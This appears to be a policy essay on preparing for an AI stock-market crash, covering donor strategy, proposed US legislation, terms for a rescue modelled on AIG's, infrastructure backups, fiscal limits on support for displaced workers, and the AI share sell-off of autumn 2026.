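Funding would fall by less if donors drew on their capital to keep grants steady, as a large foundation can. Some donors hold AI shares so that they will have the most money if AI advances fastest. This works if transformative AI comes first, but it leaves them short of money if a crash comes first and AI keeps improving. Keeping enough cash to pay two years of promised grants would prepare them for both cases. Selling all their AI shares would cost them more in forgone gains, as Todd thinks those shares could rise tenfold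 relative to the market if AI transforms the economy. Some of his readers replied that donors who own shares in AI companies have a reason to treat those companies leniently.

In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, posted when OpenAI was worth $300 billion, the activist Remmelt Ellen urged donors to fund experienced organisers from outside the AI safety movement. He sees a crash as an opportunity for them to unite artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists, religious groups and others while AI companies are short of money and unpopular. He prefers organising during a crash to waiting for an AI disaster, because by then AI would be more capable and the industry might still find political backing.

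For his plan to work, a crash has to weaken the companies, and groups that often oppose each other have to agree on what they want. One reader replied that richer companies would buy the failed developers, people would keep using AI, and only investors would be angry. Another expected unused data centres to make computing cheap, which would help the AI companies that survived. Ellen agreed, and worried that researchers with cheap computing and no products to sell might invent more efficient kinds of AI. Donors who like the plan would still need to fund it before the crash, because organisers need years to build a coalition.

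### Drafting laws before a crash

Ganesh Sitaraman and Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre on regulation, want Congress to debate now how it would respond if an AI bubble burst. In *We Must Prepare For an AI Bubble Now*, an article for *Time*, they argue that policymakers had few ideas ready in 2008. One exception was the consumer financial protection agency, which Elizabeth Warren had proposed before the crisis and which became law. The boldest proposals for public banking appeared only years after Congress finished its reforms.

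Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, offers a full programme:

- ban suppliers from buying shares in their customers, if such deals turn out to be a direct cause of the crash;
- buy data centres from insolvent owners and run them as a public cloud;
- expand unemployment insurance and create a jobs programme modelled on the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s;
- separate companies that make AI models from companies that own data centres, as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial from investment banking.

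Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash Now*, a summary of the programme, adds that companies should have to disclose all data-centre deals. Ramzanali explained in Tech Policy Press' *What to Do if the AI Bubble Bursts* that he does not assume a crash is certain. He argues that Congress wastes crises when it has no bills ready. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), he gives the example of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that misused Facebook users' data. The scandal led to many hearings, but no privacy bills were waiting for a vote.

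A draft is useful only if it fits the crash that happens. Separating models from data centres would not prevent a failure caused by debts between companies that are already separate, such as OpenAI and the firms that rent it computing power. Imposing a ban on investment by suppliers during a crash could cut off some developers' last source of money. Ramzanali expects chipmakers' shareholders to reinvest the profits in AI more widely, but few would do so while prices were falling. His programme also includes a ban on advertising based on personal data, which has little to do with a crash and would bring powerful new opponents.

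Support from both parties is also uncertain. Vanderbilt Law School's *Elizabeth Warren, Marsha Blackburn Headline VPA Bipartisan Event* reports that Senator Warren, a Democrat, discussed AI debt and the lessons of 2008, while Senator Blackburn, a Republican, presented a draft law to protect children and creators. A senator could easily support action on one of these issues but not the other.

The history also points to a different order of work, with the terms of a rescue as the most urgent thing to draft. Congress took less than three weeks over the rescue, compared with 22 months over the Dodd-Frank Act. Sitaraman and Ramzanali complain of months of inaction before the act, while Ramzanali's paper says Congress put it together too quickly for proper debate.

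### Influence lost to China

Chatham House expects American AI companies to raise prices after a crash and concentrate on richer customers. Chinese companies could then sell cheaper models to developing countries, often as part of larger infrastructure projects. Each added layer of infrastructure would make it harder for those countries to switch suppliers, and China might gain opportunities to spy. Chatham House wants American policymakers to quickly separate useful technology from speculation, and warns that new limits on chip exports would be hard to enforce.

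This depends on American prices rising. If a crash left many data centres idle, as Ellen's critic expects, the strongest American companies could cut prices instead. A public cloud might also help, because the government could buy computing time cheaply and offer it to partner countries. But the government would need to act within a few years, before the chips became obsolete.

### Who qualifies for a rescue, and who loses

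Many American legislators oppose any bailout. On 28 October 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters proposed a resolution against bailouts. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) reports that the resolution covers AI companies and lenders that become insolvent because of AI, and that it would send failing businesses into bankruptcy. *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (Townhall, 2026) reports that it would also rule out emergency loans and executive payoffs, while supporting aid for workers and retirees.

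The resolution is not binding, and such promises are hard to keep. On 29 September 2008, the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue. American shares fell almost 9% that day, and the House passed a revised rescue four days later. Even people who oppose all rescues therefore have a reason to settle the terms in advance.

The first decision is who qualifies for emergency loans. Ramzanali points out that AI companies don't face runs as banks do. A bank can fail over a weekend because its depositors withdraw their money, but a court can keep a data centre open for months while it sorts out the owner's debts. This supports limiting emergency loans to lenders whose failure would cut off credit to others, and letting AI companies go through bankruptcy.

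The second is who takes the loss. Suppose an AI cloud company owes its lenders $100 billion and owns assets worth $70 billion.

| Response | Lenders get | Old shareholders keep | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court sells the assets | $70 billion | Nothing | None |
| Lenders swap $40 billion of loans for all the shares | $60 billion of loans and shares worth $10 billion | Nothing | None |
| The government puts in $30 billion for an 80% stake | $100 billion of loans, fully covered | 20% of the company | $30 billion |

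The government's stake mostly benefits the company's lenders, even though it looks tough on shareholders. After the rescue, the company's assets only just cover its debts, so the government has paid $30 billion for shares that are worth nothing unless the company recovers. Making lenders share the loss costs the public less, but some of them may be banks or insurers that would then need rescuing themselves.

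### What the rescue of AIG did and did not secure

AIG, an American insurer, had promised to cover banks' losses on mortgage investments and could not pay what it owed. On 16 September 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. In return, the government took a 79.9% stake, charged interest 8.5 percentage points above a standard bank rate and replaced the chief executive.

These terms were severe for shareholders, but the banks that had bought AIG's protection later received everything they were owed. AIG did not name those banks until March 2009. That month it also paid about $165 million in bonuses, which the original loan had not prevented, to the division that had caused the losses. The government had eased the harsh terms within two months of the loan, cutting the extra interest to 3 percentage points because the payments were weakening the company.

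The Fed had only hours to act, so it largely adopted terms that private bankers had drafted for a loan they then decided not to make. The bankers had written those terms to protect a lender's money. If only financial terms have been drafted when an AI company fails, the rescue will probably contain no safety conditions.

An AI developer needs some conditions that AIG did not. A company short of cash might dismiss the people who test its models or protect them from theft. A rescue could require it to:

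- keep its security and testing staff until a sale is complete;
- get government approval before it transfers model weights, the files that make up a trained model;
- give outside evaluators access to its most capable systems;
- publish its leases, guarantees and investments in customers.

Every condition makes the company less attractive to a private buyer, so the list should be short. Several measures could help the conditions survive a hurried negotiation. Officials can publish a standard contract in advance, with only the amounts left blank. Congress can write the most important conditions into law so that nobody can drop them overnight. The government can pay in stages, after an inspector confirms that the company has kept its promises. It can also announce any later concession within a week.

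Congress would probably have time to impose such terms on an AI company. Since 2010, the Fed has been able to make emergency loans only through programmes open to many firms, so it could not lend to a single developer as it did to AIG. The president could still look for money elsewhere in the budget.

### Preparations that also serve an AI emergency

Backup communications, manual controls and spare equipment help whether a storm, a bad update or an AI-assisted attack causes the failure. The think tank CNAS (2025) wants the federal government to build the capacity to contain serious AI incidents, and much of that capacity could come from ordinary emergency planning.

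| Preparation | In an infrastructure failure | In an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Backup communications | Repair crews can coordinate when phone networks fail | Officials can check that an order is real when AI can imitate voices |
| Manual operation | Staff can run pumps and switches without computers | Staff can disconnect a faulty AI system without stopping the service |
| Spare equipment | Operators can replace burnt-out transformers in days or weeks instead of a year or more | Companies can replace computers they no longer trust |

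A backup has to be independent of the main system. In the American aviation failure of 13 November, the faulty router flooded the backup line as well. For an AI emergency, governments and AI companies need at least one communication channel that doesn't run on the same cloud services as their other systems, with passwords agreed in person. Satellite phones and radio could provide it at little cost.

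In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. Operators lose the ability to work manually when experienced staff retire or companies remove the manual controls, so they need to practise with the computers switched off. Some services are too large to run by hand. A bank can't process millions of payments on paper, but it can decide in advance which ones to make first, such as wages and payments to hospitals.

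Sharing makes spare equipment cheaper. If ten electricity companies each have a 5% chance of losing one large transformer in a given year, and their losses are independent, two shared spares are enough in about 99% of years, so each company doesn't need its own. But a solar storm or a coordinated attack could destroy several transformers at once, and customers might then lose power for months. The companies should therefore share enough spares to cover a disaster that hits several of them together.

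Spare computers that run the same software as the originals have the same flaws. An offline copy of essential data can matter more than spare machines. When malware wiped out the shipping company Maersk's network in 2017, the company rebuilt it from data on a computer in Ghana that had survived because a power cut had disconnected it.

A war over Taiwan is the largest infrastructure risk, and none of these preparations would replace the advanced chips lost in one. Governments could store chips for hospitals, grids and emergency services, but a stock large enough for AI development would cost far more and soon be out of date.

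### Less money for displaced workers

A shock also makes it harder for the government to help workers whom AI later displaces. American federal debt rose from about 35% of GDP in 2007 to about 70% in 2012, as tax revenue fell and the government spent more. It is now around 100%. If another crisis added 20% of GDP, or about $6 trillion, the interest would cost about $290 billion a year at 4.8%, which is close to the rate the government paid on ten-year loans in early November 2026. The same money would give ten million displaced workers $29,000 each per year.

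Displacement also reduces the revenue that would pay for support, just when more people need it. Most federal revenue comes from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls, so it falls when people lose their jobs, unless the government taxes the profits that replace their wages.

State governments reached their fiscal limits sooner than the federal government after 2008. Most states borrowed from the federal government to keep paying unemployment benefits. At least eight then cut the maximum duration of benefits below the usual 26 weeks to rebuild their funds. A worker displaced by AI after the next recession could face similar cuts. Ramzanali's proposal to expand unemployment insurance would help only if the federal government paid for much of it.

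The United States can still fund support despite high debt because it borrows in its own currency. Congress approved pandemic relief in March 2020, when the debt was already around 80% of GDP. But inflation was low then and interest rates were close to zero. Both are higher now, so large borrowing could raise the government's interest costs further.

Two preparations would make support less dependent on the public mood after a crisis. Congress could pass the law for automatic income support before the shock. If it rescues companies, it could also keep a public stake in them, as Ramzanali suggests. Those shares would be worth most if the AI industry recovered and did well, which is also when AI might displace the most workers. But the amounts could be small. The government's profit of nearly $23 billion on AIG would give the same ten million people a one-time payment of about $2,300 each.

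### What people did as AI shares fell

Autumn 2026 is a first test of these predictions, though the effects of the sell-off are hard to separate from those of the elections.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | The Nasdaq reaches its record |
| 28 October | Casar and Waters propose to rule out rescues |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| 5 November | The Nasdaq falls 5.5% |
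| 12 November | Jensen Huang resigns from Nvidia |
| 19 November | Senator Adam Schiff argues against rescues in the *Wall Street Journal* |
| 20 November | The Nasdaq falls 5.3% |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang after pressure from President Trump |

The fall began before the elections. The Nasdaq was already almost 7% below its record by the close on 4 November, although some of that loss came that day, after the results. The Korea Times traces investors' worries about financing to a rise in interest rates late in the summer. The elections probably explain much of the drop on 5 November. There were no new restrictions, as IBTimes UK's *Tech Stocks Just Crashed by $2.3 Trillion* (2026) points out, so investors were reacting to laws that Democrats might pass later. By 20 November, the scandal that led Huang to resign was a third cause. A financial analyst in The Standard (2026) named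 both the elections and doubts about whether AI spending would pay off as causes.

Opposition to rescues predates both the fall in share prices and the election. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez spoke against one in 2025, and Ramzanali's programme ruled one out in March 2026. Casar and Waters acted after shares had begun to fall but before the election result was known, so the campaign might explain their resolution, but the Democrats' victory cannot. Schiff wrote after both the fall and the election, and planned to introduce the first such resolution in the Senate. The simplest reading is that the fall drew attention to an existing position and the election gave its supporters more power, which they can use from January.

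We can learn little about the fall in AI shares from voters' support for limits on data centres, because communities were already objecting to higher electricity costs and pressure on local resources while the shares were still rising.

The White House moved in the other direction. A presidential adviser rejected AI bailouts in November 2025, but by June 2026 Trump was talking about government shares in AI companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. This was months before the sell-off, so falling prices did not prompt the idea. It came up again before the election, in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026).

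Trump's intervention at Nvidia on 23 November is better evidence of how he responds to a fall. *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026), from the progressive news site Common Dreams, reports that Nvidia's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion that day and that Trump's own shares gained up to $15 million. Critics called the intervention a bailout, which stretches the word because taxpayers put no money into Nvidia. Still, the intervention shows that a president may act within days and ask for little in return. Rules for a real rescue should keep anyone who owns the company's shares out of the negotiations.

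Leicht was right that critics of AI would use a sell-off to make their case. Senator Bernie Sanders told AI companies that they would get no bailout, and in Common Dreams' *'Not One Dollar'* the campaigner Jeff Hauser called the boom a "boondoggle". But demands for safety have not lost respectability, as Leicht feared they would. After the elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an immediate pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. This is a single example, but her demand makes sense only if AI is powerful. The sell-off has so far spread more doubt about AI companies' finances than about the technology, and Leicht's prediction about safety demands depends on doubt about the technology.

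The public is angry, as Ellen hoped, but the companies are not weak. Anthropic still completed its share offering during the sell-off, and the biggest companies kept building.

There is little public evidence of how safety funders have responded. Anthropic's shares lost more than 20% soon after their debut on 19 November, which reduces what donors who hold them can give. Yet the offering raised more than investors valued the whole company at in early 2025, so anyone who has held shares since then is still far richer. Funders' budgets for 2027 will be a better test of Todd's prediction than their November grants.

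The laws passed by the next Congress should make it easier to tell whether voters or the fall in the markets mattered more. If legislators mainly limit data-centre construction, they will be following the voters. If they mainly require companies to disclose their debts, the fall in the markets will have mattered more, especially if Republicans vote for it too.
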